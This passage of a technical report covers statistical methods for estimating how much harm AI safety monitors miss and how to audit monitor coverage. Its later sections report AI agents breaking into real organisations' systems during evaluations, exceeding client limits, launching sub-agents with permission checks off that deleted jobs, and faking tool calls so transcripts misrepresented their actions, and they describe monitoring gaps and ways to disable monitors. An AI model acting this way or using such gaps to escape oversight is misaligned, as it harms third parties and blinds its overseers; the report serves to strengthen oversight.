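where yᵢ is 1 if the judge finds a miss and 0 otherwise. Dividing by qᵢ is called inverse-probability weighting. An exchange with a tenth of the usual chance of selection counts ten times as much when it does come up, so the estimate is right on average. The developer has to record every qᵢ, and none can be zero. The ideal, as Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, sets out, would be to draw only from the rare cases, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Every sample would then give the exact answer, but anyone able to do this would already know which exchanges were misses.

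In practice, developers use a score to guide which exchanges they label. Suppose the top 20,000 exchanges all score 0.4 and the rest score 0.01, except for one miss that the monitor scored at 0.0001. If the developer draws exchanges in proportion to their scores, that miss has only one chance in about 35,400 of appearing among the 5,000 labels, and would add about 35,400 to the estimate if it did. This raises the standard error to 207, compared with 141 for random sampling. Nearly every sample would leave out the miss and give the developer no sign of the problem. Even if the monitor had given 1,000 misses a score that low, 97% of samples would include none of them.

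Adding a small constant, or floor, to every score prevents this. With a floor of 0.01, the standard error in the same example is 83, nearly as low as with the optimal stratified split.

Pinterest uses a floor in its daily measurements of how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item the sampling weight

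w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from the company's safety models, and ε is the floor. The exponents ν and γ set how much views and risk matter, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The score affects only which items a language model labels, so a score that becomes less accurate over time should widen the confidence intervals without biasing the estimate.

Across three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone. That doesn't mean Pinterest needs proportionally fewer labels, because the 4,000/1,000 split in the running example finds 32 times as many misses as random sampling but has the same standard error. A simulation by the Pinterest team did show narrower intervals, but it assumed that fewer than one in 5,000 violations score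 below 0.2, which leaves out the confident misses that cause the problem.

A larger γ concentrates the labels on high-risk items. In the team's simulations, values between about 0.5 and 2 worked well, and precision fell sharply above that. If a calibrated score gives each exchange's true chance of being a miss, and that chance is small but never zero, drawing exchanges in proportion to it gives, on average, exactly the same variance as drawing them at random. The heavier weights on unlikely misses cancel the benefit of finding more of the likely ones. This is why the 4,000/1,000 split, which matches the 80 and 20 misses in the two groups, gained nothing. Variance is lowest when the draw probabilities are proportional to the square root of each exchange's chance of being a miss.

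To detect overly uneven weights, Pinterest's dashboards report an effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

where a is the weight of each labelled item. For the 4,000/1,000 split this is about 1,040, far below the 5,000 labels bought, because 1,000 labels have to represent 98% of the pool.

### Combining strata with importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. They divide the pool into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and draw items within it in proportion to a power of a score. The estimate is

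ε̂ = Σ wⱼ · (1/nⱼ) · Σ z/(Nⱼqⱼ)

where wⱼ is stratum j's share of the pool, z is 1 if the classifier was wrong about an item, and qⱼ is the item's chance of selection in each draw within its stratum. The strata guarantee that every part of the pool gets labels, and the scores direct those labels towards likely errors.

They tested the design on six datasets with known labels by simulating hundreds of samples from each. The table gives the design's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 6 means random sampling would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

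| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 600 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

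The combined design usually did best, with much larger gains on the industrial and digit data than on the others. If the efficiency of 6.32 carried over to the running example, the standard error would fall from 141 to 56. It may not carry over, because even the industrial classifier's error rate is about 44 times the share of misses in the unflagged pool. Adaptive importance sampling, which updates the draw probabilities as labels arrive, did better still on the digits, with an efficiency of 10.3. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) introduced this version for data with one very rare class. The adaptive method needs labels in several rounds, however, rather than in one batch.

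Marsigli and Lopez de Haro say that the design is robust to badly calibrated scores, but they didn't test this by distorting the scores. The closest they came was the breast cancer data, where the scores predicted errors poorly. Across eight sample sizes, importance sampling alone had an efficiency between 0.81 and 1.09, mostly worse than random sampling, while the combined design stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7. This is encouraging, but the test set had only 285 cases and about seven errors. On the credit data, the combined design did slightly worse than random sampling at several sample sizes, though the differences could be due to chance.

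Their theory doesn't guarantee an improvement either. The combined design beats stratified sampling only if the scores reduce the variance within the strata on average. The condition for beating importance sampling is less reliable, because the proof gives an item the same weight whether it is drawn from the whole pool or from its stratum. That is correct only if both designs give each stratum the same share of the labels.

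Dividing labels among strata in proportion to their size can also waste the information in a good score. If a developer used the two score groups above as strata and every exchange within a group had the same score, the combined design would match the last row of the table of splits, with a standard error of 140. It makes more sense to form strata from something else, such as subject or model version, and use the score to guide the draws within each stratum.

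### Labels for training and labels for measurement

Developers often choose which inputs to label in order to improve the monitor rather than to measure it. In active learning, a common method, the judge labels the inputs on which the monitor is least certain, which usually lie near its threshold. These labels help training because they show where the boundary between harmful and harmless should be. Training on a label that confirms a confident and correct verdict changes the monitor very little.

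The same labels give a poor estimate of the miss rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that labelling the least certain inputs tends to overestimate a model's errors, because those inputs are harder than average. If a developer labelled 5,000 exchanges from the top 20,000, found a miss rate of 0.4%, and applied it to the whole unflagged pool, they would estimate 3,960 misses instead of 100. Applying the rate only to the top 20,000 would give about 80 misses and leave out the 20 confident ones. Labelling more inputs near the threshold can't correct this, because inputs elsewhere have no chance of being drawn.

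Uncertainty may not be a good guide to errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) covers a language model that picks the best of several answers. The gap between its scores for the answers explained only 2.5% of the variance that better sampling could have removed. Labeling randomly chosen inputs was almost as efficient as any targeted method tested, so the paper recommends random sampling.

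A developer can use the same labels to train the monitor and measure its performance if every exchange has a known probability of being selected, with a set minimum, and the measurement weights each label by the inverse of that probability. Once the monitor has trained on those labels, its performance on the same exchanges no longer shows how it does on new ones, so the next measurement needs a fresh sample.

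### A second score

The monitor's score is a particularly bad guide to its confident misses, since by definition it gave them low scores. Kossen and colleagues recommend choosing inputs with a second model, called a surrogate. If the original model is used as the surrogate, the surrogate "can never disagree" with it, so inputs can be chosen only by the model's uncertainty. The researchers found that a surrogate from a different model family works better, and that even random forests, a much simpler method, can help test neural networks.

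Suppose a second monitor picks out 10,000 of the 970,000 low-scoring exchanges, and these contain 15 of the 20 misses. With three strata and the optimal split, the standard error falls from 80 to 54. If the second monitor made the same errors as the first, its 10,000 exchanges might contain no misses, and it would not help. If the first monitor is a probe, a small language model is a reasonable second monitor, given the evidence that the two make different errors. If running it on all traffic would cost too much, the developer could use it to score a random 100,000 exchanges and choose from those which ones the judge should label.

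Categories of input can also serve as strata if the monitor works much better on some than on others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratified human review saves the most when a model predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others, especially if the well-predicted group is large. Very long documents and conversations with many turns would be good candidates for separate strata because probes can miss far more attacks in them than in short prompts.

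### Severity strata

Counting every miss equally can also misallocate labels. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) describes an early alternative. The company samples posts in proportion to their views because it wants to measure exposure to bad posts rather than the number of them. A developer can similarly weight misses by severity. The best number of labels for each stratum is then proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the harm that the monitor lets through there.

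In the earlier example of expected harm, 95 of the 100 misses did one unit of harm and 5 did 1,000 units each, for a total of 5,095. An estimate from a random sample of 5,000 exchanges has a standard error of about 31,500 units, and the sample has only a 2.5% chance of including any of the five severe misses. Now suppose a stakes probe picks out 50,000 unflagged exchanges that include all five. The optimal split assigns 98% of the labels to that group, which reduces the standard error to about 7,200 units and raises the chance of finding a severe miss to about 40%. The estimate of total harm is still very rough, but the developer is much more likely to discover that severe misses exist.

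This split leaves about 93 labels for the other 940,000 exchanges, so it depends heavily on the stakes probe. If the probe overlooked one severe miss, that exchange would contribute a standard error of about 100,000 units. With an equal split it would contribute about 19,000, but the chance of finding at least one of the five severe misses in the high-stakes group would fall from 40% to 23%.

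## Correcting the monitor's counts with judge labels

The monitor in the running example flags 10,000 exchanges, ten times as many as the judge would call harmful, so its flag rate greatly overstates the rate of harm. Estimating that rate from 5,000 judge labels alone would ignore the monitor's verdicts on the other 995,000 exchanges. Two main methods combine the judge labels with the monitor's verdicts to estimate the total number of harmful exchanges. That total also gives the miss rate, because the judge can check every flagged exchange to count the 900 harmful ones, and the remaining harmful exchanges are the ones the monitor missed.

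Most recent papers on these methods call the cheap model "the judge" because it replaces human raters. In this report, that model is the monitor and the human raters are the judge.

### Rescaling by sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is another word for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. If a share θ of the traffic is harmful, the monitor's flag rate is

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

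Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ̂ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, p is 0.01, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.99089. The estimate is 0.00089/0.89089, or 0.001, which is exactly right.

But the developer has to know the specificity very precisely. Since 91% of the flags are false alarms, the numerator is the small difference between the flag rate of 0.01 and the false-alarm rate of 0.00911. An error of 0.001 in the specificity moves the estimate by about 0.0011, which is more than the true rate of harm. If the developer measured 0.99189 instead of 0.99089, the estimate would be 0.0021, and if they measured 0.98989, it would be negative.

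Errors of that size are normal. With a random sample of 5,000 exchanges, the estimated specificity has a standard error of about 0.0013. In roughly a quarter of such samples, the estimated rate of harm would be zero or less, and in another quarter it would be more than double the true rate. Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. A developer who did this could report no harm only because the labeled sample happened to include a few more false alarms than usual.

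The formula also assumes that the monitor flags positive cases more often than negative ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the monitor never flags anything, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula gives no answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines model judges that check customer transactions handled by AI agents, concludes that the true rate can't be inferred from a flag rate near zero.

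*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents broke limits set by the client while testing computer systems for security flaws. An automatic check proved some violations, and a model reviewed the remaining records for others. An expert then labelled 100 of those remaining records without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had caught all 36 violations the expert found, and its estimated specificity was 90.5%. The correction lowered the estimated violation rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 30.0% to 22.6%.

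For another agent, Trinity Large Thinking, the model flagged 9.3% of the remaining records, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone, so the correction counted all 16 flags as false alarms. The choice of labelled sample affected the estimates even more. On an earlier set of 100 records, the model's specificity was only 65.4%, and using that figure would have reduced the estimate of additional violations to zero for six of the eight agents. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly measured the error rates again on the new records and treated the corrected figures as a secondary analysis.

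### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The developer takes the monitor's flag rate and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample:

θ̂ = p − (1/m) · Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

Here m is the number of labels, ŷⱼ is 1 if the monitor flagged exchange j, and yⱼ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful. A false alarm adds 1 to the sum and a miss subtracts 1. On average, 5,000 random labels include 45.5 false alarms and 0.5 misses, so the average error is 0.009 and the estimate is 0.01 − 0.009 = 0.001. The estimate is right on average however bad the monitor is, as long as the labels are a random sample of the same traffic.

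However, it can be much less precise than the labels alone. If the monitor and judge disagree on a share d of the traffic, the standard errors are approximately

plain prediction-powered inference: √((d − (p − θ)²)/m)

labels alone: √(θ(1 − θ)/m)

With d at 0.0092, plain prediction-powered inference has a standard error of about 0.00135, or 1,350 exchanges in the million. Using only the 5,000 labels and ignoring the monitor gives a standard error of about 0.00045, a third as much. The difference comes from the false alarms, whose number typically varies by about 7 from one sample to the next, while the number of harmful exchanges varies by only about 2. Each sampled exchange represents 200 in the million.

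A tuned version, introduced in *PPI++* (2023), reduces this noise by giving the monitor's verdicts a weight λ:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ · (p − p_lab)

where ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that the judge calls harmful and p_lab is the share of it that the monitor flagged. Setting λ to 0 uses the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference. The best value is approximately the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the monitor's. In the running example this is 0.09, nearly the same as the monitor's precision, so each flag counts as about a tenth of a harmful exchange.

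Suppose the 5,000 labels include 5 harmful exchanges, all of which the monitor flagged, and 52 false alarms, a little more than average. The table compares the estimates from this sample and their standard errors, in exchanges per million. The true total is 1,000.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1,000 | 447 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | About −400 | About 1,500 |
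| Plain prediction-powered inference | About −400 | About 1,350 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | About 875 | 429 |

The tuned version avoids the damage, but the monitor's million verdicts lower the standard error by only about 4%, as much as roughly 430 extra labels would. Drawing the 5,000 labels separately from flagged and cleared exchanges, in the best proportion, would lower the standard error to about 180. The sampling design therefore matters much more here than the choice of correction.

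Plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the labels alone only if the monitor disagrees with the judge less often than a monitor that never flags anything. The monitor in the running example disagrees on 9,200 exchanges, while one that never flags anything disagrees on only 1,000. The cautious monitor described earlier raises no false alarms, so it disagrees only on the 400 harmful exchanges it misses, and its standard error is about 280. It is therefore better for counting harmful exchanges, although it catches fewer of them. A developer could use a high threshold for counting and a lower one for deciding what to review.

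These standard errors are also less reliable than they look, because they are based on about five harmful examples. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which also uses a model's predictions to choose which inputs to label, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events. The confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

### Which correction wins

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods when the labelled examples are a random sample of the data. They proved that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction unless the monitor is perfect. They also proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, the best-tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as any standard estimator can be under this sampling.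 In their simulations, the tuned version's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain version's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

The simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%, so they don't show how the intervals behave at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 10% of the votes as labels, 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the sensitivity and specificity correction. The comparison didn't include intervals from labels alone, but the usual formula gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26 with 41 to 49 labels, so the model's verdicts probably added little.

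*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows when the sensitivity and specificity correction beats labels alone. If the two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the inputs are positive, and the requirement rises as positives become rarer. None of the seven models tested on Chatbot Arena met this requirement, though one did on an easier benchmark. In the running example, where sensitivity is 90%, the monitor raises 9,100 false alarms, but the correction beats labels alone only below about 720.

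The older correction has the advantage of still working when harm is more common in the labelled set than in the traffic. Suppose a developer measures the monitor on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful. The monitor flags 45.5% of the set, so its average error is −4.5 percentage points. Plain prediction-powered inference would subtract this error from the traffic's 1% flag rate and estimate that 5.5% of the traffic is harmful, 55 times the true share. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harm is, so Lee and colleagues' estimator stays centred on the true share.

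The correction is valid only if the monitor is as accurate on the labelled examples as on the traffic, for harmful and harmless cases separately. Safety test sets often break this condition by including harmless prompts that resemble attacks. In the running example, using the Gemini cyberattack probe's 6.7% false-alarm rate on harmless security questions would make the estimated harm negative.

Reusing one set of error rates for several models carries a similar risk. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two small language models on biology questions, where one was 4.8 percentage points better. When the correction used error rates measured only on the weaker model's answers, it put the stronger model 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The tuned version of prediction-powered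 inference used labels for both models' answers and put the stronger model ahead, but overstated the difference roughly threefold.

Fiedler's formula shows how little has to change for this to happen with rare harm. If model B's error rates are used for model A, the bias in A's estimate is

(θ · Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) · Δspecificity) / J

where Δ means A's value minus B's and J is B's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Suppose a company updates the model in the running example and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.91% to 1.0%. The corrected estimate would double, although the amount of harm had not changed.

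Fiedler recommends reporting J and the difference in J between the models as warning signs. In the running example, J is 0.89, higher than any value in his study, and the update would change it by only 0.0009. These checks can detect a poor monitor or a large change in its accuracy, but the developer would see no warning sign here.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

The methods so far reduce the monitor's output to a yes or no, which discards information. In the earlier table of scores, 60% of exchanges scoring above 0.9 were harmful, compared with about 3% of those scoring between 0.5 and 0.9. With 5,000 random labels, giving each of the four score bands its own weight would lower the standard error from 429 to about 356.

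*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a method that uses such scores. The developer collects expensive labels for a slice of the data, typically 5% to 25%, and fits a curve that converts a cheap score into the average expensive label. The curve cannot fall as the score increases. A more elaborate version also accounts for response length, since model judges often favour long answers. The developer then applies the curve to all the data and adds the average remaining error on the labelled slice, much as in prediction-powered inference.

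The next step is a test of whether the curve still works for a new system, such as another model or a changed prompt. The developer buys a fresh set of about 50 to 200 labels for that system and calculates the average of

ε = expensive label − calibrated score

If this average is zero for the system as a whole, the calibrated scores give the right average. If the test shows that it differs from zero, the developer should fit a new curve or stop reporting absolute figures for that system.

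Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap scorer and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, as the judge. The 95% intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the true value. With calibration and an allowance for uncertainty in the curve, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In the test on new systems, a larger model, a changed prompt and a rerun of the original all passed. A system told to give unhelpful answers failed, because the calibrated scores overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

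That failure was easy to catch because the system was deliberately bad and the error was enormous. The error was subtler in a test on code, where GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 on average. A developer who has a model assess its own conversations, as Anthropic does with Claude, should therefore run this test on those conversations.

The method also beat the sensitivity and specificity correction on preference data where about half the labels were positive, with a typical error of 0.004 compared with 0.061. The result reversed when the labelled set was 30% or 70% positive and the test data was 51% positive. The calibrated scores were then off by about 0.14, while the older correction remained nearly unbiased.

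The test on new systems is very weak when harm is rare. Suppose an update raises the rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.5% without changing the monitor's scores. A random sample of 200 exchanges would still contain no harmful ones 37% of the time. The initial slice is also large, since 5% of a million exchanges is 50,000 labels. Those labels alone would estimate the number of harmful exchanges in the million with a standard error of only about 140.

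Landesberg and Narayan stress the more basic limit that an average error of zero doesn't guarantee accurate scores within subgroups or at the extremes of the range. In the running example, the calibrated scores could miss all 50 cases of an unusual kind of fraud and overstate other harm by 50 cases, and the total would still be correct.

One suggested check is to average the error separately within each tenth of the data, ordered by score, so that opposite errors are less likely to cancel. Tenths are too coarse when harm is rare. In the running example, 97% of exchanges score below 0.2, so the lowest nine tenths would contain only exchanges below that score, and the top tenth would mix all the flagged exchanges with 90,000 cleared ones.

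### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups at once, not only across all inputs together. For every group g and every band of scores I, the average of

(y − f) · [input is in g] · [f is in I]

must be close to zero, where y is the expensive label, f is the calibrated score, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The usual procedure looks for a group and band where the average is too far from zero, adjusts those scores, and repeats until it finds no more.

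*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to models that choose the better of two answers. The calibrator receives the model's score and an embedding, a list of numbers a language model computes to represent the text. It can cover any group that the developer names and marks in the data, such as comparisons where the first answer is longer. It can also cover an unnamed group if the group's pattern of errors can be recovered from the embedding, even if the embedding doesn't identify exactly which inputs belong to the group.

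The paper tests the method on five sets of human preferences, looking for bias based on an answer's position, its length, or whether it came from the judge's own model family. Multicalibration reduced the three kinds of calibration error by a median of 64%, 60% and 46% without naming these groups. Naming them reduced every error further, and nearly halved the remaining error related to length on a large set of safety prompts. Accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

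For a safety monitor, the developer could name very long documents, conversations with many turns, or each language. The method protects much less against a new kind of attack that nobody has named, particularly if the labelled data contain no examples of it. An embedding may not capture the relevant pattern, and attackers can change their inputs after the developer fits the calibrator.

Rare groups are a problem even when the developer names them. The guaranteed limit on a named group's error grows as the group shrinks, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its share of the inputs. With similar scores, the limit for a group that makes up 0.5% of the traffic is ten times as large as the limit for one that makes up half. A random sample of 5,000 labels would include about 25 exchanges from the smaller group, perhaps none of them harmful. The experiments mostly tested common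 groups, and the remaining errors were largest on the smallest dataset, which had 709 comparisons.

A monitor can also be correctly calibrated within a group but unable to pick out the harmful inputs in it. Suppose 20 of 2,000 very long documents contain an attack, and a probe that averages over tokens gives all 2,000 nearly the same low score. If the calibrator uses only length and score, the best it can do is give every long document a 1% chance of being harmful. The estimated total of 20 would be right, but the developer would still have to send all 2,000 documents to the judge to find the attacks.

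## Auditing a monitor in service

A test measures how a monitor performs on the day of the test. Once the monitor is in service, the developer may accidentally switch it off in some places, run it on only a sample of traffic, discard its flags or change it. An audit therefore has to establish whether the monitor ran, on what share of the traffic, how much harm it missed in that share, and whether these findings still hold after the latest update.

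Suppose the monitor runs on a share c of the harmful inputs and flags a share r of those, and later filters and reviewers uphold a share s of these correct flags. The share of harmful inputs that somebody acts on is then

c · r · s

Developers usually report coverage as a share of all traffic, but c is the share of harmful exchanges that pass through the monitor. Suppose 1% of the exchanges in the running example bypass the monitor. If harm is as common among them as elsewhere, this adds about 9 misses to the existing 100. But if 300 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges bypass it, the monitor catches 630 of the other 700, and a total of 370 are missed.

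OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of this kind. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company reported less than 0.1% of traffic as unmonitored. That figure could be correct, but it described internal coding agents and left out certain cybersecurity evaluations, on which the monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during those evaluations its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

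### Coverage

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives unusually detailed figures on the company's monitoring of its staff's AI use. The table is based on the extracts in thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*. Both monitors are large Claude models that check traffic after it has occurred, and they cover most internal users.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6, response only | All |
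| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, response only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents | Opus 4.8, prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8, prompt and response | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

Opus 4.8 also checks everything that Opus 4.6 flags. A second stage then filters and summarises the flags, and researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive actions) a week. Some non-coding uses are exempt.

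The sampling rates apply to single responses, so a long session is more likely than a single response to be checked at least once. If ten impactful actions are sampled independently at 25%, the chance of at least one check is 94%. At 0.2% it is 2%, and a session would need about 350 actions for a 50% chance. An agent's prompt usually includes the session so far, so a check on a later action can reveal an earlier one, though only after any damage is done. About half of the text from common agent software reaches the prompt-and-response monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

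Low sampling rates are better for estimating how common a problem is than for catching it. An audit will nearly always miss a single severe action in the group sampled at 0.2%. Even an estimate requires knowing the true sampling rate, which is difficult if the sampling is inconsistent.

ai.rud.is also places that summer's cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during evaluations, in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is probably too generous. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that the pipeline did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise names evaluations, especially those run by third parties, as what the company's monitoring work had missed. Staff generally ran automated reviews on a sample of those transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since extended the pipeline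 to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

An agent can also leave the monitored area mid-task. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the sub-agents only from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

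METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found two similar gaps when a staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026. Calls from sub-agents went unmonitored, and changing one software setting mislabelled an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be checked. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the sub-agent bug within 24 hours.

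Anthropic acknowledges other simple ways to disable the monitoring. In April, it argued that its models didn't seem to know about them, so the missing coverage acted like a fixed loss of recall. This argument is reasonable for accidents, but the loss would grow if a model or an attacker learned where the gaps were.

Even a monitor that runs on everything and makes no errors can miss activity if its records are incomplete or falsified. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques for faking tool calls, which made the recorded commands and results differ from the real ones.

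### Eleven months without a classifier

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites figures from the August report that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic, generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

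Counting flags separately for each platform would have exposed the problem. Anthropic's newer probe-and-classifier system would have refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 flags, so if a platform of that size has none, its monitor almost certainly isn't running. A developer can find such a fault within a day by sending a known harmful prompt through every platform every day and checking that it is flagged.

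Those checks work only if someone remembers that the platform exists. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time classifiers among the protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and rated the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and has since raised the February rating from very low to low. An audit should start from a separate record of everything that can send requests to a model, such as access keys or computing bills, because starting from a list of monitored systems would repeat this mistake.

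After discovering the lapse, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5, a general model prompted to look for harmful biological content, to screen every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

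The red-teaming transcripts deserve more attention. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have given them cover. Even if none of the 30 sampled transcripts was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could have been, at 95% confidence.

The rescan also doesn't show how much Sonnet 5 missed. If Anthropic can list the red-teaming exercises that sought harmful biological content, it could estimate this by checking what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. It could also read a random sample of the cleared transcripts, though it would probably find very little. Anthropic's other argument for low harm doesn't depend on the rescan's recall. Most of the conversations were short, and serious help with a weapon would probably take repeated exchanges over weeks.

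### Checking misses against another source

The most useful evidence about a monitor's misses comes from cases that people found without its help. OpenAI has checked the monitor for its internal coding agents against such cases. The monitor reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and actions. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported, along with others they had not.

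Ecologists use the same kind of comparison to count animals. If the monitor correctly flags M harmful cases, employees report E, and B cases appear in both groups, then

estimated total = M · E / B

estimated recall = B / E

When the monitor has flagged every reported case, B equals E and the estimated recall is 100%, but this estimate is less certain when there are fewer reports. At the 5% level, 10 reports would support a recall of at least 74%, 30 reports at least 90%, and 100 reports at least 97%.

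These figures assume that reported cases are no easier for the monitor to catch than unreported ones. That is unlikely, because employees mostly report what they notice, such as deleted files or a strange message, and a monitor will probably catch those too. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions, of which 400 are conspicuous and 600 subtle. A monitor that flags all the conspicuous ones and 200 of the subtle ones has a recall of 60%. If employees report 100 conspicuous actions and no subtle ones, the monitor will have flagged every reported action, and the calculation will wrongly give a recall of at least 97%. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that the monitor catches what employees would notice, but weak evidence about how well it catches subtler actions.

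The result also concerns an expensive judge rather than a cheap monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and humans reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. A probe or a distilled classifier might do much worse. But a developer who already runs such a judge can measure a cheap monitor very precisely by running it on the same traffic and counting the harmful cases that only the strong model flags. That count would still omit cases that both miss, and there may be more of these when a monitor comes from the same model family as the agent. OpenAI also runs other monitors, including older models, on the same trajectories.

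A better check uses information the monitor doesn't have. Network logs record a connection whether or not the agent mentions it, and a cluster's records show which jobs disappeared. Such evidence can also show where the pipeline lost a case. In two incidents described in the April update, Claude Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. Anthropic's monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focused on other risks.

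Developers can also plant known cases. In one test, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four on to researchers. With so few transcripts, the true share it passes on could be from 28% to 99%. The August figures look worse. According to thezvi, the second stage lost most of the true positives in two tests while reducing false positives by a factor of about 185.

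A team that can read only 50 trajectories a week has to do some filtering. If it picked 50 of the 10,000 flagged exchanges in the running example at random, it would expect to find only four or five harmful ones. Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

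### Searching 481 million transcripts

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had written in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

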